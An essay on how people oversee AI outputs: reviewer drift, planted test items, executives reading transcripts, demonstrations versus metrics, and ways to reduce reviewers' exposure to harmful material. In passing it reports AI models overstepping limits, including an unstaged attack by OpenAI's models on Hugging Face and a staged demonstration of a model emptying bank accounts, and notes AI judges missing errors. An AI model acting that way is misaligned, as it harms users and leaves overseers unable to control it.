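Some content moderators become more watchful in their own lives. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation of Facebook's moderators for The Verge, Casey Newton describes a former moderator who had mapped every escape route from his house and slept with a gun at his side. His caution may be a symptom of trauma, but a person who views violence all week also has a very unusual sample of human behaviour to judge his neighbours by. Nobody has shown that such people become stricter at work, but a reviewer who has come to expect predators might see grooming in an innocent question about a child's bedtime.

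The same man told Newton that he no longer believed 9/11 was a terrorist attack, and another former moderator had begun to question parts of the Holocaust. Their jobs had repeatedly exposed them to conspiracy theories. Psychologists call the tendency to believe repeated claims the illusory truth effect. Lin and colleagues tested whether professional moderators are prone to it.

The researchers worked with TaskUs, an outsourcing company whose moderators in the study were mostly in India and the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After filling out some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Seeing a headline once before raised belief in it by about three percentage points,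 about equally for true and false headlines.

The second experiment tested a remedy on another 239 moderators. Some rated the headlines for interest when they first saw them, as before, while others rated them for accuracy. Among those who began with interest, repeated false headlines scored 0.09 points higher than new false ones on a six-point scale. Beginning with accuracy removed this effect, both among the moderators and in larger samples of the general public in India (997 people) and the Philippines (1,184).

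The effect of a single exposure is small, but Lin and colleagues cite evidence that it grows with further exposures. Each experiment took place in one session, so we don't know whether the remedy would keep working through months of repetition. What reviewers are judging also matters. A moderator who checks facts already has accuracy in mind, but someone who rates a chatbot's tone may read the same false medical claim forty times without asking whether it is true. Her company could occasionally ask her to mark a reply's accuracy as well.

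### What a fixed metric can and cannot hold still

A classifier that nobody retrains will give the same transcript the same score in January and in December, whereas a reviewer's score may change as they get used to cruelty or compare today's outputs with last month's. If a company runs that classifier on random samples from both months, a reviewer's drifting standards can't explain a change in the flagged rate, but a change in the users or a new style of answer that the classifier handles badly still could.

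However, people decide what the classifier counts. If the reviewers in the table label the data for its next version, that version will learn to flag 35% of borderline transcripts, and the dashboard will show the reviewers' drift as a change in the chatbot. Lin and colleagues have a related worry that moderators who come to believe false claims could produce worse training data for the software that flags such claims.

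Drift can also affect the definition a metric uses. The engineers in Vaughan's account worked from written criteria, which they revised as damage accumulated. A safety team that has seen hundreds of sycophantic conversations may write a definition that covers only the extreme ones, and the metric will then apply that lenient standard to every conversation. If an AI model grades outputs against written instructions, the standard may also change when the company replaces the model, even if nobody edits the instructions.

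### Checks on drift

Hidden test items have the best evidence. A company mixes transcripts with known answers into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewer gets right. Evans and colleagues did this with scans for nine months, and no radiologist reported that a planted scan stood out. They suggest using the method for routine audits. Airports insert fake weapons into images of real bags, tell screeners when they have spotted one, and retrain those whose scores fall too low.

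Planted items can also improve detection if there are enough of them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 images with known targets to every 250 real ones helped students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. The only one that worked was an earlier version of this idea, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

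Measuring drift takes far fewer planted items than correcting it. In the students' experiment, one image in six was planted. The radiologists saw so few planted images that cancer remained rare, and they kept missing it. But a manager can detect a problem with even a small number of planted items. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted harms, her true miss rate is probably between 19% and 44%.

The planted items also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, planting helped mainly with the letter that was planted more often. A company that plants only suicidal conversations shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing delusions, and it can't plant examples of a harm that nobody has discovered. It should also plant borderline and harmless transcripts, because obvious harms can't show whether a reviewer has become too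 strict.

Bringing in new reviewers may help only briefly. The students in the dot experiment changed their standards within a single session, so the standards of a newcomer who starts on an improved system could drift on her first day. She would also bring her own starting standard. She would be more useful if she read old and new transcripts in random order with the dates removed, since any drift would then affect both about equally.

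The film experiment gives some support for rotation, since people in it recovered within five days. But rotation can also cause drift, because the share of bad outputs differs between queues. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a clinician who moves from an emergency room, where disease is common, to a workplace clinic, where it is rare. A reviewer who moves from a flagged queue to random transcripts makes a similar change. She could begin with a set of known cases and get feedback on each. Lyu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it in real jobs.

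Written standards with examples give reviewers something to return to, but may not be enough alone. Lyu and colleagues found that people's judgments shifted in the same direction with or without examples. A company can check whether a standard has held by having reviewers re-score old transcripts without seeing the original labels. This measures drift whatever its cause.

Suppose the reviewers in the table re-score the transcripts from before the update and mark 35% of the borderline ones as harmful, which raises the earlier harm rate from 1.30% to 2.05%. By their current standard, the rate fell to 1.25% after the update, a drop of 39%. By the original standard, it fell from 1.30% to 0.50%, a drop of 62%. A decision-maker could reasonably use either comparison. The dashboard showed a 4% drop because the reviewers used the original standard for the first month and the current one for the second.

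## What happens when decision-makers look for themselves

A decision-maker who doubts a figure on a dashboard could read some of the transcripts behind it, but she rarely has to because that is somebody else's job. The reviewers and contractors who see the worst outputs have little say over a launch, and the executives who approve it mostly see numbers and summaries. OpenAI's testers could object to HH but couldn't stop its launch. Public officials are even further from the outputs and may rely on journalists' accounts of what other people have seen. In November 2026, for example, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI after the news site Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

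There are three main arguments for having decision-makers look for themselves. Someone who has seen the harm a decision might do may feel more responsible for it. She may also learn of problems before anyone has softened the wording, and her staff will notice that she cared enough to look. Nobody seems to have tested these arguments on AI executives, so the evidence comes from a psychology laboratory, hospitals and politics.

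### Distance and responsibility in Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram ran the obedience experiments that Slater later recreated with a virtual learner. An experimenter told participants to keep giving the learner stronger electric shocks, though the shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Milgram ran many versions, some of which changed how directly the participant dealt with the learner. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists how many people went all the way to 450 volts in each version.

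| Participant's position | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Gave the shocks, with the learner silent in another room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Gave the shocks, and heard the learner scream in another room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Gave the shocks, with the learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

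Each version had only 40 people, so the true difference behind the drop from 62.5% to 40% could be anywhere from about 1 to 44 percentage points. But when Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, with 740 participants, closeness still predicted lower obedience after they allowed for other differences between versions. A personal tie seems to matter too, as only 3 of 20 participants went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative. In a recent experiment of the same type, Grzyb and Dolinski found that people may obey less if they have first taught the learner (*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 2025).

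An executive who approves a release and leaves the rest to others is most like the participant who only read out the questions, the role in which people found it easiest to go along with harm. But reading a transcript seems closer to hearing the learner through the wall, which made almost no difference, than to being in the same room.

Milgram's participants were also under orders. When participants could choose the voltage, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum, even though the learner was in another room. An executive has more freedom than most of Milgram's participants did, so distance may affect her judgement less. She may still feel pressure from a launch date or an impatient board.

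Researchers also disagree about whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Jarrett (2017) described one sceptical analysis in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) used an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts.

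On the other side, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris argue in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that the great majority of participants said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications worldwide. All of these analyses rely on what people said about their beliefs, and someone who had just pressed the 450-volt switch had good reason to claim he had suspected a trick.

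If Perry and colleagues are right, closeness may have reduced obedience by making the pain more believable. Executives would still have a reason to look, since they may suspect their staff of exaggerating a harm. But looking would then work by convincing them that the harm is real, and a report they trusted could do the same.

People who are exposed to harm don't always attend to it. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Participants who continued to the maximum shock broke the rules of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6% of sequences before they stopped. The recordings can't show whether people talked over the screams out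 of anxiety, haste or a wish not to hear. An executive may similarly skim a distressing transcript and move on to the next agenda item.

### Managers who visited the wards

In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested whether hospital managers learn more by going to see the work than by waiting for reports. They randomly selected 92 American hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month programme that began in January 2005, with the other 68 as controls. Twenty hospitals completed the programme, and 48 of the controls answered the final survey.

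In each round of the programme, senior managers such as the chief executive and the head of nursing spent 30 minutes to two hours watching people work in one area, such as the emergency department. They also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. Managers and staff then decided what to fix and who would be responsible. A round took about three months, and then the managers moved to another area.

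Managers found 1,245 problems through the visits and meetings, but the programme appeared to make matters slightly worse. Tucker and Singer asked nurses to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas that took part and stayed at 3.80 in the control areas. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size and a low starting score, the researchers estimated the effect at −0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to −0.01. Tucker says in CBS News' *The Dangerous Game Played by 'Walking Around' Managers* that she had expected the opposite.

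The effect on nurses' views was small, and patients may have been no less safe. The hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, and the researchers found no significant link in public data on clinical outcomes. The visits may also have made nurses more aware of existing faults. A safety officer at one hospital said that it caused resentment if staff became more aware of problems and then saw no solutions. Her hospital's emergency department had one of the largest falls, from 4.3 to 2.0.

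Tucker and Singer then compared the participating areas with one another. Nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems had been easy to solve, and where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the fixes. Solving the problems with the highest scores for severity multiplied by frequency made no significant difference. Staff in one emergency department spent an entire meeting ranking their problems, had no time left to discuss solutions, and solved none of the problems.

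In one of the most improved wards, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medication at the same time, so the hospital moved it to a larger space. The chief operating officer called it "a little thing" but said that watching the nurses work had made the difficulty obvious. Advocates of direct observation hope for this kind of result, but seeing the problem helped only because he could get the room moved.

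The paper overstates both relationships. It equates a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of easy problems with a one-point gain in nurses' ratings. But the coefficient of 1.00 is for a change from no easy problems to all easy problems, so a 27-point rise corresponds to a gain of about 0.27. Similarly, a 23-point rise in the share of problems assigned to senior managers corresponds to about 0.18, not 0.79. The researchers also didn't assign these approaches at random, so a well-run ward might solve more easy problems and improve for other reasons too. The result for easy problems comes from only 24 areas in eight hospitals.

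The finding about easy problems may not apply to AI companies. Nurses notice quickly when someone buys a blood pressure machine, so easy fixes are likely to improve their ratings. Safety staff might also be happier if an executive fixed their slow review software, but that wouldn't fix a rare and dangerous fault in the model. The finding about senior managers seems more likely to apply, because an executive who has seen a problem and is responsible for it can pay for the fix or delay a launch.

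Earlier studies of executives' safety walk-rounds, a similar practice, give mixed results. Tucker and Singer describe seven hospitals that started walk-rounds. Only two kept them going for three years, and those two reported that staff had a better opinion of the hospital's approach to safety. Nobody reported results for the other five. At a Veterans Affairs hospital, the safety climate worsened on two units with walk-rounds and held steady or improved on two without them. In another study, hospitals with a wider improvement programme that included such visits did no better than controls.

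Another study found that walk-rounds improved the perceptions only of staff who took part in a visit. This matters for the argument that looking shows staff their work counts, since most of an executive's staff will not be present when she reads a transcript. Singer still sees value in visits, and says in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that staff take note when safety is clearly a priority for senior managers, who have the power and money to change things. Because managers have that power, it is worse when they look and then do nothing.

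Like the hospital managers, OpenAI's executives already had reports of the problems, in the security warning and the users' emails. Looking more closely might still have made them take those problems more seriously.

### Two presidents and what they watched

On 10 October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that the film was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". Reagan, whose policy was already to maintain a strong deterrent, concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have one and to prevent nuclear war.

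By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he was planning how to use the film. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and say the film showed why the country had to keep doing what it was doing. That day he discussed new channels to the Soviet Union with his secretary of state, because he thought the Soviets were afraid of being attacked. He also attended a briefing on America's plans for a nuclear attack and found it "most sobering".

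Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow, but historians disagree about how much the film contributed. Craig (2023), in *'The Day After'*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy, though he already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Luc-André Brunet thinks it would be an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War. In Brunet and Fryers (2023), *'Can anybody hear us?'*, he calls it one factor among many.

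The diary supports Brunet's view. It is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but on the day he watched it he took it as support for what he already believed. The talk of new channels came more than five weeks later, and he attributed it to Soviet fears, not to the film. A vivid experience can make someone more determined without changing what they want to do.

Joe Biden's staff told a similar story about the executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard voice cloning, which can fake a conversation from three seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI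 sinks a submarine. The Independent's *Biden reacts to watching deepfakes of himself* reports that he joked at the signing about a deepfake of himself, saying he had asked himself, "when the hell did I say that?"

The order addressed fakes by directing the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. It also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which had little to do with fake images. Biden had many other reasons to issue an order. Companies had already made voluntary commitments, labour and civil rights groups were pressing for action, and the European Union was close to passing its own law. He also thought the government had responded too late to social media. The fakes may have made him more impatient, since he told his staff to move faster than government normally does. But an aide's praise for the president's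 curiosity on the day of the signing is weak evidence that the fakes changed his decision.

### A bank robbery for a congressman

In June 2026 Anthropic gave a closed-door demonstration of its Mythos model to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. The company told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and it did. The model then found and fixed the same weakness. Garbarino also described an unnamed model that took 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker, according to Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026).

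"They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he told Punchbowl News, according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026). He wanted Congress to act but said he didn't know what the answer was. He praised President Trump's executive order on AI-driven cyber threats and backed a regulatory framework that two other representatives had proposed.

Before Garbarino spoke, the Federal Reserve had held emergency discussions about Mythos with the heads of major banks in April, and the Trump administration had suspended foreign nationals' use of the model. Garbarino might well have supported the order and the framework without seeing the demonstration of a bank robbery. The demonstration seems to have given him a strong sense that something had to be done, but little idea of what. He thought 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on, so he may at least have become better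 informed than they were.

A month later, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bill followed an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face that no company had staged. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the bill, though its sponsors may already have had a draft. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, and in September Congress returned from recess to urgent warnings about AI and little agreement on whether or how to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

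One frightened committee chair could not have settled that disagreement. An executive who can delay a launch on her own authority can more easily act on her alarm, so these political cases may understate how much seeing the worst outputs would affect decisions inside a company. They may also overstate the effect, because officials who talk to reporters about a demonstration are probably the ones it affected most.

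### Who picks the demonstration, and who picks the metric

Whoever chooses what a decision-maker sees can influence what she decides. Anthropic chose to show a bank robbery, which is frightening but also good advertising for a model that can repair the weakness afterwards. The company was already giving selected firms, including JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some Republicans dismiss AI companies' warnings as a way to make money. The danger could be real even if the companies have that motive.

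A demonstration also leaves out how often the model fails. Suppose an attack works in 2% of attempts. A company that tries it 200 times has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of getting at least one success to show. A visitor who sees only the success may think the model can do it on demand.

One shocking case can also draw attention away from a larger but less dramatic risk. A lawmaker who has watched a demonstration of an AI system emptying a bank may devote her only hearing on AI to cyberattacks rather than to how chatbots reply to suicidal users. That might be the right choice, but she can't tell from a demonstration that covered only one of the two risks. The research on causes of death and identified victims suggests that it is hard to predict how far a vivid case will distort her estimate of the risk it shows, but the demonstration would give her no reason to consider the other risk.

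Whoever picks the metric can steer a board member just as easily. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent safety metrics, and an update affects none of them. If each has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^20), and the company can put that one at the top of the report. It can also choose the definition of harm, the denominator and the older model it compares against. The board member may be less suspicious of a percentage than of a staged bank robbery, because a percentage looks neutral.

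Whether a demonstration or a metric is easier to check depends on what a decision-maker wants to know. To find out whether a system can do something at all, she can check a demonstration on the spot, without training in statistics. She can change the request, name a different target or ask to see it again. She can also ask how many attempts failed and whether the bank was a simulation, which neither Raw Story nor The News International mentions. Other people can check some claims without her being there. For example, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and the flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so programmers with no ties to Anthropic can examine it.

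A decision-maker who wants to know how often something happens needs a metric, because no number of demonstrations can tell her. A good analyst can check a metric thoroughly, but only with its definition, the sample and the classifier's error rates. Companies often withhold these, as OpenAI did with its estimate for psychosis and mania.

A decision-maker can check part of a metric by reading transcripts herself. If she reads ten drawn at random from those the company counted as harmful, and ten from those it counted as harmless, she will learn roughly what the labels mean. She might find that most of the "harmful" ones are crude jokes, or that a "harmless" one encourages a delusion. Twenty transcripts are far too few to measure a rate, but they can show her that the company is counting the wrong thing. She or someone outside the team has to draw the sample, because otherwise the team is again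 choosing what she sees.

### A few hours a year

Such reading would take a decision-maker very little time. The moderators in Gauthier's survey abroad spent three hours a day, or roughly 700 hours a year, on potentially distressing material. A board member who read transcripts for an hour before each quarterly meeting would spend four hours a year. The evidence on trauma comes mostly from people who did such work every week, many of them every day, so it is a poor guide to how those four hours would affect her.

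Even brief exposure can do harm. A single image can stay with someone, and an executive may have a history of trauma her colleagues don't know about. She should know what kind of material is coming and be free to stop. But she can stop much more easily than a moderator with a quota, and she can usually read a description of an image instead of looking at it.

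## Ways to reduce exposure and what each one costs

A board member can stop reading a transcript she finds unbearable and still do her job, but a reviewer with a queue to clear usually can't. Employers and researchers have therefore looked for ways to make reviewers' work less harmful by altering the material, supporting the people who read it, or screening it with software first. A measure is worth having if it reduces distress without hiding what the company needs to know. Several popular measures don't reduce distress, and some of the others hide too much.

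### Altering the image

Since 2019 Facebook and Microsoft have offered moderators controls that blur an image or remove its colour. These controls are meant to make blood and wounds less alarming.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) describes the first evaluation of such tools, which Karunakaran and Ramakrishan ran in 2019 with Google's own moderators and review queues. The moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then with altered ones for two more. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive mood, such as feeling interested or alert. The 37 who switched to blur reported less positive mood, and some said blur was frustrating to work with. Neither change affected negative mood, such as feeling upset or afraid. All the moderators saw the ordinary images first and knew when the change came, so their expectations may partly explain the improvement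 with greyscale.

Das and colleagues thought that reviewers might do better if they controlled the blur. They paid each online worker to sort three pornographic, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw the originals and some saw a fixed blur. The rest started with heavily blurred images, which they could clear with a slider, by clicking on small patches, or by hovering the mouse over a patch for as long as they wanted to see it.

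A strong fixed blur cut accuracy by 27 percentage points. Workers who could hover to unblur the images were as accurate as those who saw the originals, and took about as long. Only 18% of the hover group expected such a job to leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals, but their negative mood was no better. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only 38 and 30 people, who were imagining a whole job after seeing nine images.

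In 2026, the same psychologists who studied whether judging an image adds to the harm of seeing it ran a stricter test. They randomly assigned 309 online workers to see 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, either unaltered, in grey or with a fixed blur. Afterwards, the participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. All three groups had become more anxious and felt worse, by about the same amount. Neither alteration reduced the number of intrusive memories or made them less distressing.

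In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and about half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. The 110 who chose grey or blurred images did no better on mood, anxiety or number of intrusive memories, and they rated their intrusive memories as more distressing. More sensitive people may have been more likely to choose the altered images. If so, the alterations might have helped them, since they did no worse on the other measures than less sensitive people. The first experiment avoids this problem because it assigned formats at random, and it found no benefit.

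The researchers suggest that viewers imagine whatever an alteration hides. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. Participants who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details, but the experiments can't show that this cancelled out the benefit of the blur. In the second experiment, people who had chosen an alteration had a less vivid mental picture afterward than people who had seen the originals, but felt just as bad.

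The participants were also online workers who looked at 32 images in half an hour, while moderators look at hundreds a day. Nobody checked on the workers a week later. The blur was fairly mild, and the researchers had replaced or adjusted any image that test viewers couldn't identify through it. They were right to, since moderators have to know what they are looking at, but a stronger blur might have protected people more.

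It would also have reduced accuracy more, if results for video apply here. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 280 online workers each watched ten clips of car crashes and answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars. They rated ten negative emotions before and after. Each row of the table covers 40 people.

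| What participants saw | Negative emotions that rose significantly (of 10) | Correct answers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blurred clips | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale clips | 6 | 21.1 |
| Clips redrawn as cartoons | 0 | 13.2 |
| Originals, with pleasant videos in between | 1 | 21.1 |
| Originals, with an encouraging text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Originals, with an encouraging video | 6 | 22.9 |

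Lee and colleagues conclude that the cartoon filter and the pleasant videos reduced negative emotions, based on comparing each group with its own starting point. But one group's rise can be significant while another's, almost the same size, narrowly misses significance, so the first column probably exaggerates the differences. The cartoon filter's drawback is much clearer. It can hide details such as how many cars crashed, and that loss of detail may well be why the crash is less upsetting.

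A company that reviews an image generator's output could reasonably offer greyscale and a hover control, since neither seems to reduce accuracy much and some reviewers like them. But it shouldn't give those reviewers longer hours on the assumption that the tools protect them.

### Imagined glass and baby animals

Guides for journalists who handle graphic footage suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 online workers who sorted 32 images. About half were told to imagine the glass, described where it would stand on their desk, and got three reminders as they worked. Their mood and anxiety worsened as much as the others'. In the five minutes afterwards they averaged 9.4 intrusive memories, compared with 9.9 for the others.

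The paper's title is slightly too strong. Among the 148 people who rated their intrusive memories, those who had imagined the glass found them less vivid (4.8 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive. The first two differences remained significant after correction for testing eight characteristics. But the memories were not significantly less distressing, and McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique because it may give people a false sense of protection.

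One of their side results supports that worry. Among people who imagined the glass, anxiety rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 6 to 24 for the 40 who described it as helpful, and by 3.7 points for the 60 who did not. The glass probably didn't cause the difference, since people who were more upset may have had more reason to believe that something was helping them. A company that asks its reviewers whether a measure works could therefore get the most favorable answers from the people who are doing worst.

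The imagined glass did not make participants feel further from the images, perhaps because a computer screen was already between them. Other ways of creating mental distance may work better. McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which such techniques reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation. In other experiments, imagining that a picture is moving away reduced emotional arousal, but this would need to be tested on moderators.

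Showing people pleasant images during breaks has had mixed results. McDonough and colleagues report that Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) showed experienced moderators pictures of baby animals and similar material during breaks in a simulated task, and that the moderators' stress and distress rose. Cook's team suspected compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from taking on other people's hardships. Pleasant videos seemed to help in the car-crash experiment, but its participants were ordinary online workers, and people who have spent a year reading threats may respond differently.

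This evidence is about what reviewers should do during breaks. It isn't a reason to shorten breaks, because breaks also reduce the time reviewers spend on the material.

Participants in Lee's experiment read an encouraging text about how their work could help reduce car accidents, but nine of their ten negative emotions rose, including guilt. This kind of general encouragement seems less helpful than hearing what one's own work has changed.

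### Softening the words

Much of what a chatbot's reviewers see is text, which becomes unreadable when blurred. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that rewrites the text instead. The tool puts a grey box over the name of the group being attacked and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In the study, a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" became one blaming a hidden group for an "embarrassing moment". The reviewer could click on either part to see the original.

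The researchers had 80 people judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Each of four groups had 20 people.

| Version | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 18.1 |
| Phrases softened | 3.66 | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 25.2 |

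Mood fell sharply in all four groups, and the differences between them were not significant. A study with groups of 20 could easily miss a moderate benefit, but the full tool showed little sign of one. On a scale from −24 to 24, mood fell by 10.7 points among people who used it and 10.1 among those who read the originals. Even so, three-quarters of the people who saw softened phrases said the softening had protected them.

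Park and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The task may have been too short for any protection to show, since people who read the originals finished in about 18 minutes. People who saw softened phrases also spent about 40% longer on the task, so they were exposed to the milder material for longer. And they put effort into working out what the comments had originally said. One participant pointed out that anyone who reads "a person with foggy mind" can guess the insult. As with the blurred images, reviewers who have to judge hidden material may try to work out what it is.

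The tool did not make people worse at deciding what to delete. Overall accuracy was 75–80% in every group, and the differences in the share of hateful comments deleted could be due to chance. But some people who couldn't see the originals later wanted to delete comments they had kept, often because the tool had hidden a slur.

The lower severity ratings are a bigger problem for AI oversight. A company usually has software to count its bad outputs, and needs people partly to judge how bad they are. If reviewers score softened transcripts, the company will think its users saw milder outputs than they did. In conversations about suicide, the exact words may also distinguish a passing thought from a plan.

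A company could still use softened text to sort conversations into categories, then show the original to whoever scores severity. It would need to allow for the extra time, since at the speeds in Park's study, a reviewer using the full tool reviews 28% fewer comments per hour.

### Support at work

Employers can also leave the material unchanged and support the people who read it. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who had access to a resilience programme. It compared scores from their first three months with scores from up to 16 months in. Secondary traumatic stress and perceived stress did not change significantly. Burnout fell slightly, but so did resilience and the satisfaction moderators took in helping others.

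Savio and colleagues conclude that moderators who used the programme were not at significant risk of growing distress during the study. Encouragingly, scores held steady for more than a year, far longer than most research on moderators lasts. But everyone in the study could use the programme, so the results can't show what would have happened without it. The average could also have stayed level because moderators who became ill resigned and stopped answering. The researchers recommend that future studies use experiments. All of them work for TaskUs, which runs the programme.

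More than 80% of the moderators surveyed in *Content moderator coping strategies* talked to colleagues about difficult material, and those who did had less distress, fewer trauma symptoms and higher wellbeing. Talking to people outside work was not linked to these outcomes, and neither was using the employer's wellbeing services, which two-thirds of the moderators had done. However, moderators whose employers offered such services were less distressed. Similarly, moderators who felt able to talk to a manager were less distressed, but actually talking to one was not significantly linked to distress.

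This is a poor reason to cancel counselling. People tend to seek help when they feel bad, so a service that brought very distressed moderators back to average would look useless in a survey that questioned everyone once. The apparent benefit of having services available may also be misleading, because employers who pay for counselling probably treat their staff better in other ways. Even the result for colleagues has this weakness, since people who are coping well may find it easier to talk.

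Counselling also can't help people who avoid it or can't afford it. Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who stayed away because they feared traumatising the counsellor. One contractor without the right health insurance had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to see her psychiatrist. A fifth of the moderators in the coping survey worried that their services were not confidential, and this group was more distressed than the rest. An AI company could address some of these problems by giving contractors the same health insurance as employees and using outside counsellors who already know what the work involves.

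Paid time to talk with colleagues costs little and has the best survey evidence of any kind of support. The main danger is that reviewers who discuss a case before scoring it will influence one another's scores, so they should record their scores first.

### Limits on days as well as hours

None of these studies assigned moderators to different daily limits, so the case for limits is based on common sense and the moderator surveys. Those surveys linked distress to seeing such material every day, but not to the number of hours a day. If exposure causes the distress, limiting the number of days moderators see the material may help more than limiting the hours.

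Suppose a team of five has ten hours of distressing material to read each week. If one person reads for two hours every day and the other four read almost none, Spence and DeMarco's averages predict distress scores of 16.9 for her and 12.3 for each of the others, or 13.2 across the team. If each person reads for two hours on a different day, the predicted score is 12.7 for everyone. Sharing the reading barely changes the team's average, but it lowers the highest predicted score from 16.9 to 12.7.

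Sharing the work exposes more people to the material, and some may have good reasons to avoid it. No single reviewer sees all the cases, either. If five reviewers each read one strange conversation about the secrets of the universe, each may take it for a one-off. They would need a shared list of oddities and a regular time to go through it.

### Letting software read first

An AI reader can go through far more conversations than any team, without the lasting distress they can cause people. It could save people an enormous amount of reading but may not spare them much distress, because the conversations it passes on to them are the bad ones.

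A reviewer who reads 50 flagged conversations a day, 6% of them harmful as in the earlier classifier example, sees three harmful conversations a day. If an AI reader removes enough false alarms that half of what reaches her is harmful, she will see 25 a day in the same number of hours. To keep her exposure at three, the company would have to cut her quota to six conversations a day. Some reviewers may prefer the new arrangement anyway. Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderators would rather review a few severe cases than many mildly offensive ones, which take more thought. But a company that uses AI to make its reviewers more productive shouldn't claim that it is also protecting them.

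OpenAI uses AI judges to look for unnamed problems in conversations where the user's mood got worse, but even a good AI reader can miss mistakes that users don't mention. In one case that Sheahan describes, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of data the user wanted to keep. The judge could diagnose the mistake because the user came back to complain. If the user had closed the window instead, the judge would have had no evidence of the mistake.

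In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because the drafts sounded distressed, a signal that a calm scammer would not have set off. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", since the person at risk was the recipient.

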